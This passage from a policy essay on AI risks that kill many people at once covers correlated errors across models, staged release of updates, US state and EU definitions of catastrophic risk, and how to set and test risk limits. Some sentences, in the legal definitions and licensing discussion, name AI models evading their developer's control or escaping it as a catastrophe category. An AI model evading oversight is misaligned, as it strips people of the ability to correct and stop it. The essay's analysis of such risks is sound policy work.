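where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The bracket is the same one that inflates the variance of the death toll when deaths are correlated. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected from independent judges. The correct answers were the majority views of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

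Majority voting among models had no advantage in a test of Colombian law either. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

Choosing a checker from another company may help surprisingly little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the second a share p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, both accept

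p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

of them. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. At a correlation of 0.36, which the researchers measured for pairs from the same family, both accept 2.9%. At 0.26, their figure for pairs from different families, both accept 2.2%, which is still more than four times the independent rate. Their actual results were worse for diversity. Shared acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal activity, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

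Checking models for contradictions is an easy way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, they share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, neither contradicts itself, and the check misses the error.

### From shared errors to shared deaths

Correlated errors don't necessarily cause correlated deaths. The language model studies used exam questions, forecasts, résumés and similar tests, and none involved a death. A shared error kills many people together only if they all encounter the situation that triggers it within a short time and nobody corrects the error before it does harm. A wrong answer to a math question rarely meets either condition. An AI system that set drug doses in thousands of hospitals could meet both if an update made it misread patients' weights and staff no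 longer checked its doses. The correlation between models' errors therefore can't be used as the correlation between deaths on an F-N curve.

### The regulator's dilemma

Buyers also have good reasons to choose the same system. Nicholas Beale and colleagues described this problem for banks in 2011 and called it the regulator's dilemma. A bank becomes safer by spreading its money over several kinds of investment, but if every bank spreads its money the same way, the same losses can ruin them all together. A regulator who especially wants to avoid joint failures may prefer the banks to differ, although each would then be more likely to fail.

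Suppose ten hospitals each need an AI system to set drug doses. The best system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, and nine rival systems each have a 2 in 1,000 chance. A failure kills one patient in every hospital that uses the system. If all ten hospitals buy the best system, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of ten deaths each year, and expected deaths are 0.010 a year. If every hospital buys a different system and the systems fail independently, ten deaths in one year are practically impossible, but expected deaths rise to 0.019 a year.

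Each hospital would choose the best system, and a regulator who counts every death equally would agree. A regulator who gives larger accidents extra weight would require different systems only with an aversion exponent above about 1.3. Using different systems helps less if they share some faults. Suppose there is a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a fault that makes all ten fail, already included in each system's failure rate. Using different systems still nearly doubles expected deaths but only halves the chance of ten deaths, so the regulator would require them only with an exponent above about 1.45.

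Using a variety of systems protects better against faults in one company's software than against errors that models share. The CrowdStrike update didn't crash Windows computers that weren't running Falcon. Chen found that combining models helps when they fail on different questions, but that simply adding more models does not.

### Releasing updates in stages

Companies can also limit the damage by giving an update to a few users first. The news site The Stack reported that CrowdStrike did this with full releases of Falcon but not with its frequent content updates, like the one that failed. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing content updates in stages too.

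Suppose an AI system has a million users, and each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that kills 1% of the people who receive it. The company can release each update to everyone at once, or release it to 10,000 people first and withdraw it if anyone dies. It can use the same early group every time or draw a new one at random for each update.

| Release | Deaths if the update is faulty | Expected deaths per update | Risk to an early user | Risk to anyone else |
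|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Same early group every time | 100 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | Practically nil |
| New random group each time | 100 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 million before the draw | 1 in 10 million before the draw |

Staged release reduces both expected deaths and the worst case, so even a regulator that isn't catastrophe averse has reason to want it. But it distributes risk unequally. With 50 updates a year, a permanent early user faces a 1 in 2,000 yearly risk, five times the level that HSE considers intolerable for a member of the public, while other users are almost safe. The early users are no worse off than if everyone received the update at once, unless the company tests less beforehand because it relies on them. Choosing a new early group for each update avoids the conflict that Keeney identified between sharing risk equally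 and preventing catastrophes. Companies often start with their own staff and early adopters, who may at least have agreed to take the risk.

An early group of users can miss faults that are rare or need a particular trigger. If a fault kills one user in a million per day, a week with 10,000 early users has only a 7% chance of revealing it. Releasing in stages would probably have caught CrowdStrike's July update, which crashed computers quickly, but not the hidden fault that arrived in February. Delay also leaves users exposed when an update protects them from a new attack.

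Withdrawing a bad update quickly doesn't always end the harm. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty Falcon update after 78 minutes, but the affected computers needed repairs by hand because the company couldn't fix them over the internet. It took until July 29, ten days later, for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations to be back online. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can switch back to an earlier version more easily, but it can't retrieve weights that people have downloaded or undo what the model has already done.

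Switching back also requires a safe alternative. Waymo could keep its cars off freeways because they could still carry passengers on city streets. Hospitals that lose their computers must use backup procedures, which Tully and colleagues describe as often poorly prepared and linked to more medical errors.

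## How do today's AI rules treat harms that kill many people?

The main AI rules in the United States and Europe single out very large harms, but none limits how often they may happen. California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition of "catastrophic risk", which covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The European Union's AI Act has no such threshold. The US government can in practice hold back a new model, but it hasn't published its criteria for doing so. AI companies mostly set their own limits, based on what a model can do rather than how many deaths it is likely to cause.

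### More than 50 people in one incident

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law in an archive of AI legislation, has the definition that the other two states followed. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The incident also has to involve the model doing one of three things:

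- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the definition in Illinois's SB 315 "virtually identical". Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

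The three states' death threshold is close to HSE's 50-death criterion, but HSE also set a limit on how often such an accident could happen. The states' only test of likelihood is the phrase "foreseeable and material", which they leave undefined.

An early draft of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that New York's first version required 100 deaths. Lawmakers in both states later halved the number of people but kept the $1 billion limit. If the two limits are meant to be equally bad, this change raised the implied value of each victim from $10 million to $20 million. It seems unlikely that either figure came from a calculation of what a death is worth.

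The Californian draft also covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Suppose someone uses a model to make a poison and kills 30 people in each of five cities over a month. The draft would treat that as one scheme with 150 victims, but under the final law a court might treat it as five incidents with 30 victims each, none large enough to count. The three laws don't define "single incident", so it would also be unclear whether a faulty update that killed ten patients in each of 20 hospitals on one day had caused one incident or 20.

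The hospital deaths would probably fall outside the definition anyway. A system that misreads patients' weights and sets the wrong doses isn't building a weapon or evading anyone's control. Murder generally requires intent or something close to it, and negligence isn't on the list. The three states' definition therefore covers attacks and models that escape control but mostly leaves out accidents in which one shared fault harms many people at once.

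### A scope rule

Unlike an aversion exponent, the 50-person threshold doesn't give more weight to larger incidents once they pass it. Suppose a model's conduct is on the list and causes 60 expected deaths a year. These could be 60 separate deaths every year, one incident a year that kills 60 people, or one incident a century that kills 6,000. Under the definition, the separate deaths are not a catastrophic risk, but both kinds of incident are. A regulator who used the definition to minimize the number of catastrophes would prefer one incident a century that kills 6,000 people to one a year that kills 60, which is catastrophe acceptance.

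The threshold makes sense only as a scope rule. It determines which risks large developers (those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) must assess, reduce and describe publicly. It can still give those risks extra weight indirectly, because a safety team with limited time will work on the risks the law requires it to document. How much extra weight they get depends on the company.

A regulator who counts every death equally could accept this if other laws deal well enough with small accidents. Families of people who die separately can sue, and a large company can afford to pay them, but lawsuits are a weak deterrent against disasters that cost more than the company is worth. This is a good argument for a scope rule that starts at some large number of deaths, but it applies to accidental disasters as much as deliberate ones, so it doesn't support the list of conduct.

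Reporting rules apply to much smaller harms. Under all three laws, a developer must report losing control of a frontier model if one person is injured, and must report the theft of a model's weights if it leads to an injury. California allows 15 days, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death, the limit is 24 hours in all three states.

### Europe's systemic risk

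The EU's AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models according to their "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, describes this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The risk must also have a significant impact on the European market, because of the models' reach or their effects on things such as public health or safety. The definition does not specify a number of deaths or a probability, and it does not require the harm to come from one incident.

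A chatbot whose bad advice about medicines kills some users one at a time falls outside the American definitions, however many people die. It could count under the European definition, because a model's reach can make a risk systemic. But its developer could argue that bad medical advice isn't specific to the most advanced models.

The Act also defines risk in general as a combination of a harm's probability and severity, but it doesn't specify how to combine them. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths fits the definition, and so does squaring the number of deaths first.

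Companies can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including major accidents, by considering whether a risk grows with the number of users, develops faster than people can respond, sets off chain reactions or is hard to reverse.

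A model's reach raises expected deaths whether or not people die together. Speed and chain reactions matter most when many people are hurt at once, as do overwhelmed hospitals and failing institutions. The Code therefore gives reasons why a large harm might be worse than its death toll indicates, whereas the American laws give a number. The Code's reasons are a better basis for extra weight, although each company decides how much weight to add. The Code's list of risk sources includes collusion and conflict between AI models, but not the mistakes that rival companies' models share.

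Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each risk. They may do this in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", or in numbers, such as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. The Code sets no limit on probability or severity.

| Rule | Size of harm | Must it be one incident? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Yes | No figure, only "foreseeable and material" |
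| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No figure | No | No figure |
| EU Code of Practice | Each company estimates it | No | Each company estimates it, in words or numbers |

### Licensing without a license

No American law requires a company to get a license before it releases an AI model. New York comes closest. From 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. But the law lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts as the statement's contents, so filing it registers the developer without testing the model's safety. Illinois has a similar requirement.

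The federal government has more real power over releases. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the most advanced models. As Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' skill at cyber operations and to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified for oversight.

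Less than two weeks later, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026).

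By June 27, the government had partly lifted the ban and was deciding which companies could use the models (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). OpenAI had also agreed to let the government screen the users of a new model. On July 1, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had allowed both Anthropic models to return. But two weeks later, the administration was still dictating which companies could access new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

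The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner (2026) could not determine which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*).

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government considers how many people a model might kill, or how likely that is. The only criterion it has described is skill at cyber operations. A model that is poor at hacking but good at designing viruses might not qualify on that benchmark. The June order shows that government action can lead a company to withdraw a model from every user within days, which would help if the model had a dangerous shared fault.

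A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar companies from deploying the most advanced AI models unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing program. Companies that broke the rule would pay at least $1 million a day.

### Why companies test capabilities

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. In the safety frameworks that followed, most of them described capability thresholds. A typical one is the ability to give someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. Once a model reaches that threshold, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

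The law now supports this approach. All three American states require large developers to publish how they identify models with capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's Code requires signatories to define capability tiers for each of its four named risks and allows them to add risk estimates. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must set their criteria before deciding on a release.

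Companies prefer capability thresholds mainly because they can test a capability before release. Whether a model crosses a risk threshold also depends on what people outside the company will do. Suppose ten people a year would try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. Expected deaths are 10 a year if each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and 0.1 a year if the chance is 1 in 100,000. A laboratory test can show whether the model answers questions about growing viruses better than most experts, but not which of these estimates is right.

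The disadvantage of a capability threshold is that it doesn't measure how many people a failure could kill. A system that sets drug doses gets the same test score whether ten hospitals use it or 10,000, but a faulty update could kill a thousand times as many people in the second case. The score also doesn't show how quickly the company could withdraw the update.

Death tolls influence which capabilities companies test. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is much higher than the 50 people in the state laws, so a company relying on it could miss some risks those laws cover.

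### Proposals for risk thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued that thresholds stated directly in terms of risk are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably. They recommended that companies decide how much risk is too much, use that to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought regulators were ultimately the most legitimate people to set the level of risk, and that risk thresholds should play a larger role if risk estimates improve.

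*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) shows how to connect the two kinds of threshold. A company first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, and then translates it into pairs of measurable conditions. One condition might be a score on a test of hacking skill, and the other the share of attacks that safeguards have to block once the model reaches that score. A reader could then check whether the safeguards are strong enough for the stated tolerance, which isn't possible if the company publishes only the test score.

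In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman and colleagues (2025) suggest thresholds for eight kinds of risk and advise companies to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds while data are scarce. They also mention that several models failing at once could cause severe harm. Companies' own thresholds rarely address this possibility because each company tests only its own models.

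Few companies have followed this advice. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and the lack of a numerical risk tolerance was one of the most common failings. Campos helped write both the proposal and the assessment, so the low scores partly reflect his view of what a framework should contain, though it is easy to check whether a company has published a number.

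State laws may discourage companies from publishing a precise risk tolerance. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A precise risk tolerance gives the state more to enforce than a vague promise does. The yearly outside audits that the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires from 2028 don't change this incentive, because auditors will check whether a company has complied with the law, including by following its framework, but not whether the risk it accepts is too high.

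The companies mainly reply that estimates of these risks are too unreliable to base decisions on. This is a strong objection to a strict numerical limit, because a company could pass or fail depending on whose estimate it used, but a weaker objection to stating any tolerance at all. A company that releases a model just below its capability threshold has already accepted some level of risk, and leaving that level unstated doesn't remove the uncertainty.

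If regulators prescribed one risk model for all AI developers, as Dutch regulators did for chemical plants, the developers' estimates would be easier to compare but not much more accurate. The Dutch model could draw on at least some records of equipment failures, whereas AI developers have no similar record of disasters.

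## What would each view require of a licence for AI?

A regulator who counts every death equally would license an AI system if it prevents more deaths than it is likely to cause and keeps each person's risk below a set limit. A catastrophe-averse regulator would also need to know how many people the system could kill at once, and whether other systems could fail with it. The two disagree most about accidents that kill thousands. If a failure could kill everyone, even a regulator who counts every death equally would refuse a licence at probabilities that many AI experts consider realistic.

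### A failure that kills everyone

If a failure would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability that it happens. A limit on individual risk therefore caps that probability without giving extra weight to deaths that occur together. The annual limit is 1 in a million in the Netherlands and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public in Britain.

Regulators meant these limits for people near a hazardous site. Applied to 8 billion people, they are very loose, since the Dutch limit allows 8,000 expected deaths a year and the British one 800,000. Some estimates of the risk from AI are still far above them. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer who favors halting frontier AI development, cites a 2023 survey of AI experts. Their median estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity was 5% or 10%, depending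 on the wording of the question. The essay notes that this is the total risk from the whole field, not the yearly risk from one project. But a 5% risk spread evenly over 50 years is about 0.1% a year, ten times the British limit and 1,000 times the Dutch one.

Extending the criterion lines to 8 billion deaths gives much stricter limits. The table compares them with two other limits from *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the physicist Adrian Kent. One is the "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. The other starts from British guidelines on radioactive waste, under which a yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that kills about five people is unacceptable. Kent lowered that probability in proportion to the world's population.

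| Basis for the limit | Highest yearly probability | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| British individual limit | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Dutch individual limit | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Asteroid test | About 1 in a billion | 8 |
| British line, 0.01/n | 1.25 in a trillion | 0.01 |
| Radiation guidelines, scaled up | 1 in a quadrillion | 0.000008 |
| Dutch line, 0.001/n² | 1.6 in 10^23 | About 10^-13 |

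Nobody designed the criterion lines for death tolls this large. The British line is drawn through a single point at 50 deaths, so applying it to 8 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 160 million. HSE warned that the point might not suit even a burst dam. The constant in the Dutch line depends on the number of sites, because TU Delft's derivation divides a national cap among 1,000 of them. For a single system that could kill everyone, the same derivation gives 1/n², which is a thousand times looser than the Dutch line. An exponent of 2 also makes the death of everyone as bad as 6.4 × 10^19 separate deaths, which is 8 billion times the number of people alive.

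The individual limit does carry over, because it protects each person to the same degree however many others share the risk. So does Kent's method, which judges a risk by its expected deaths and asks whether the public would accept a project certain to kill that many people. For a particle collider, he guessed that most people would set the limit below ten deaths. An AI system might justify a higher number if it saved enough lives. If it prevented a million deaths a year, a neutral regulator who counted only people now alive would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1 in 8,000. That risk exceeds the British individual limit and is 125 times the Dutch one.

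### A fleet that prevents 20,000 deaths a year

Benefits matter even more for smaller disasters. A fleet of driverless cars might prevent 20,000 separate road deaths a year but carry a yearly probability p that a shared fault, such as a bad update, kills 10,000 people in one day. The regulator would compare the 20,000 lives saved with p times the weight it gives the accident.

A neutral regulator gives the accident a weight of 10,000 deaths, so the two sides would be equal only if p were 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the neutral regulator prefers having the fleet even if the fault strikes every year. The table shows the highest acceptable p under other rules. The last column shows how many accident-free years the fleet would need before the regulator could be 95% confident that p is below the limit, assuming p is constant and there is no other evidence.

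| Rule | Weight of the accident | Highest acceptable p | Years needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 1 (neutral) | 10,000 | Any | None |
| Extra harm above 100 deaths | 29,800 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Exponent 1.2 | 63,000 | 0.32 | 8 |
| Exponent 2 | 100 million | 0.0002 | 15,000 |
| British line | Not used | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| Dutch line | Not used | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

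The second row uses the invented cost function, in which each death beyond 100 causes additional harm equal to that of two more deaths. With that function, or with an exponent of 1.2, the regulator would refuse the fleet only if a disaster was likely every few years.

The Dutch line has the same exponent as the fourth row, but its limit is 20 million times stricter because it leaves out the 20,000 people the fleet saves. This omission matters less for a chemical plant, whose products rarely save its neighbors' lives.

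If p is 1 in 1,000, the shared fault causes 10 expected deaths a year, and refusing the fleet for a decade would lead to about 200,000 more deaths. A regulator with an exponent of 2 would still refuse the fleet. If 340 million people share the benefit and the risk equally, the fleet lowers each person's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 17,000, while the fault adds only 3 in 100 million. By refusing, the regulator would be overruling everyone, which Fleurbaey considers hard to justify.

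A neutral regulator still has reason to demand precautions. If a backup braking system cut p from 0.01 to 0.001, it would prevent 90 expected deaths a year. At the value per prevented death that HSE used in 2008, that justifies spending about £149 million a year, or ten times as much if the regulator applies HSE's highest factor for gross disproportion.

The result also depends on what the system is compared with. Suppose a mixed fleet, with software from several suppliers, would prevent only 19,000 road deaths a year but could not suffer the shared fault. The single-supplier fleet would then prevent only 1,000 more road deaths a year, so the neutral regulator prefers the mixed fleet if p is above 0.1. With an exponent of 1.2 the threshold is 0.016, and with an exponent of 2 it is 1 in 100,000. A regulator who compares a system only with having no AI at all will therefore approve designs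 even when an alternative would prevent almost as many road deaths without the risk of a shared fault.

### One model, one company or all AI

A limit on risk must specify what it covers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, but its example is a yearly chance of at most 10% that "an LLM" (a large language model) enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the limit applies to each model separately, ten independent models at the limit would together have a 65% chance of enabling at least one such attack a year.

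Suppose 20 companies each run five models, and the limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people is 1 in 10,000 a year. If the limit applies to each model, it allows one such accident a century on average across all the companies. If it applies to each company, it allows one every 500 years, and if it applies to all AI together, one every 10,000 years. A limit on each model rewards a company for selling one product as several. A single limit on all AI avoids that, but regulators would have to divide it among the models again whenever a new one arrived, just as they would have to lower the Dutch line if the number of sites grew.

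The choice matters more to a catastrophe-averse regulator. If all 100 models are at the limit for a single model and their faults are independent, expected deaths are 10 a year. Expected deaths are also 10 a year if the models share one fault that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of making them all fail together and killing 100,000 people. A neutral regulator considers the two cases equally bad, but with an exponent of 2 the second is 100 times worse, even though each model's own risk is the same in both.

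A neutral regulator can license models one at a time and keep a running total of expected deaths. A catastrophe-averse regulator also has to know which models would fail together, and no single company can supply that information. A public body would have to test rival companies' models side by side. Researchers already do this with exam questions, but not yet with failures that could kill people.

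The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks that any failure that would prevent an airliner from landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's current guidance on aircraft systems, averages that figure over all hours flown by airplanes of the same type. If the imaginary fleet drives 50 billion hours a year, the same standard would allow 50 fatal failures a year. A shared fault that killed one person in each of 10,000 cars could then happen once every 200 years and still meet the standard, because the hourly average is the same whether the failures happen on one day or are spread over 200 years.

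### Which deaths belong to one event?

The American state laws count harm from a "single incident" without defining the term, but a licensing rule that gave extra weight to large accidents would have to define it. Suppose a flaw in a medical AI system kills five patients a day in different cities, and nobody notices for 200 days. The regulator could treat this as one event with 1,000 deaths, because the deaths have one cause, or as 200 events with five deaths each, because they happened on different days.

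| Rule | 200 events | One event | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Exponent 1.2 | 1,380 | 3,980 | 2.9 |
| Exponent 2 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 200 |

One option is to follow the FAA's guidance, which treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Failures with a common cause, for example, are not independent. This rule stops a company from counting one disaster as many small accidents. But for AI it would group too many deaths together, because unrelated deaths from a chatbot's bad advice about medicines would count as one disaster.

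A better definition depends on why the regulator gives extra weight to large accidents. If it does so because they overwhelm hospitals, it should group deaths that happen in the same region within a few days, and the medical AI's 1,000 deaths would then count as many small events. If it does so because they make people lose trust in the system, it should group deaths from one cause, even if they happen months apart. A regulator with no reason for the extra weight has no good way to choose between the definitions.

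A regulator that weighs correlated and independent deaths equally doesn't need to group deaths by cause to calculate harm, but it still needs to do so to find faults. Five deaths a day across a country might look like ordinary medical failures until someone connects them. A licence could therefore require companies to report deaths by suspected cause, whatever weight the regulator gives correlated deaths.

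### Who sets the limit?

People who want to run a project are badly placed to decide how much risk it should be allowed to pose. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up, physicists considered whether its collisions could create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. Theory gave strong reasons to think they could not. One group also used the Moon's survival to calculate upper bounds on the probability, and said in its first report that bounds as high as about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". Another group called its bound of 2 in 100 million safe, although with a world population of 6 billion that bound allowed for 120 expected deaths.

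After Kent objected, the first group removed its reassuring comments. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal study, notes that in the revised report the group said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the original report, and he knew of no attempt to get approval again. He wants experts with no stake in an experiment to help set limits well in advance.

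Like those physicists, AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends stating a maximum probability and severity for each kind of risk, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that such limits can tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. This is a reason for someone else to check the estimates as well as set the limit.

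Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority first choose an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions it covers, and that engineers then test whether the system meets it. Levy and Perl compare the first step to setting a speed limit, which accepts some deaths in exchange for mobility. Engineering can't settle that trade-off, so they want the authority to publish its choice before testing starts.

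The authority also has to decide what to compare a new system with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many AI organizations rely on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to a baseline, but choose different baselines. Suppose each company compares its new model with the riskiest one already on sale and accepts a 10% increase. After ten releases, the risk is 2.6 times what it was, even though every company followed its rule. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before any of the models existed, avoids this.

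The asteroid test has a similar flaw, because it excuses an avoidable risk by pointing to a larger one that people already face. Kent remarks that an industry killing 10,000 people a year without their consent would get little sympathy for saying that many more die of natural causes.

Consent also affects how benefits should count. According to MIRI's essay, NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission, and the astronauts know the risk and choose to fly. People who die because someone else's driverless car fails, or because a model escapes its developer's control, did not choose that risk. Vrijling's policy factor for Dutch safety rules also depends on whether people chose the risk. In the fleet example, most of the people at risk also benefit, so a regulator can reasonably weigh the lives saved against the lives lost. That is harder to defend if the benefits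 go mainly to the company's customers and the risk falls on everyone else.

### Can anyone show that the probability is low enough?

The most serious practical objection to a numerical licence is that nobody can demonstrate such small probabilities for AI. Software engineers met this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A single copy would have to run for 1,141,550 years on average to show one failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would need 114 years.

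Ten million copies of a popular AI system accumulate 10 billion hours of use in six weeks. But like Waymo's miles, those hours are weak evidence about failures that strike every copy on the same day. Six weeks of use provide only six weeks of evidence about such failures, however many copies are running. For the same reason, adding cars to the imaginary fleet would not shorten the waiting times in the table.

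Research on driverless cars reaches similar conclusions even for ordinary crashes. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) calls extremely high reliability "unachievable through testing alone". *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which a company can't be confident its cars are safe until it has deployed them widely, and can't justify deploying them widely until it is confident.

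Updates make this worse, because the record of one version is only partial evidence about the next. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example in which the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor was 80% confident that the new version was safer than the old one. The new version still needed far more testing to support a claim that it was 100 times safer than human drivers, because the 20% chance that it was not safer made the old record much weaker evidence.

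*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes one way out of the circle, "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company runs a few vehicles, uses their record to justify adding more, and repeats the process. For this to work, the record has to be detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can overrule a car's driving software. In their example, it intervenes needlessly twice and misses two dangers in 50,000 decisions. They show that logs that record only that the monitor failed, and not how, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the analyst tries to be cautious.

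Aviation has not solved the testing problem either. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that aviation's one-in-a-billion standard began as a goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. Engineers assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, and allowed each a hundredth of the total risk. The FAA says such numbers should supplement engineering judgment, not replace it. For design errors, including software bugs, it relies on "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes.

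That approach has a very good record. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the industry's standard. But "failure" here means only that the software did not work as intended. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software worked as specified, but the specification made it depend on a single sensor.

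AI developers can't simply copy the process used for aircraft. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that engineers can inspect an aircraft system part by part, whereas a model's behavior comes out of training and has no separate parts to check.

### How precise do the estimates have to be?

A regulator can sometimes use rougher estimates instead of proving a one-in-a-billion probability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) show how to produce such estimates in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They split an AI-assisted cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Experts estimate each figure without AI and then with it, and a computer simulation combines the estimates into a range of yearly losses. Murray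 and colleagues admit that there is little data on actual harm from AI to check the results against.

If each of the four figures could be three times too high or too low, the result could be off by a factor of 81 in either direction. Suppose an equally uncertain method puts the fleet's p at 1 in 1,000, so the true value could be anywhere from 1 in 81,000 to 8%. The whole range is below 0.32, the threshold for an exponent of 1.2, so a regulator with that exponent can approve the fleet. A regulator with an exponent of 2 can't decide, because the threshold of 0.0002 lies inside the range. The fleet would fail the British and Dutch lines at every value in the range. The objection that nobody can measure the risk is therefore strongest against steep exponents and strict lines, and weakest against neutrality.

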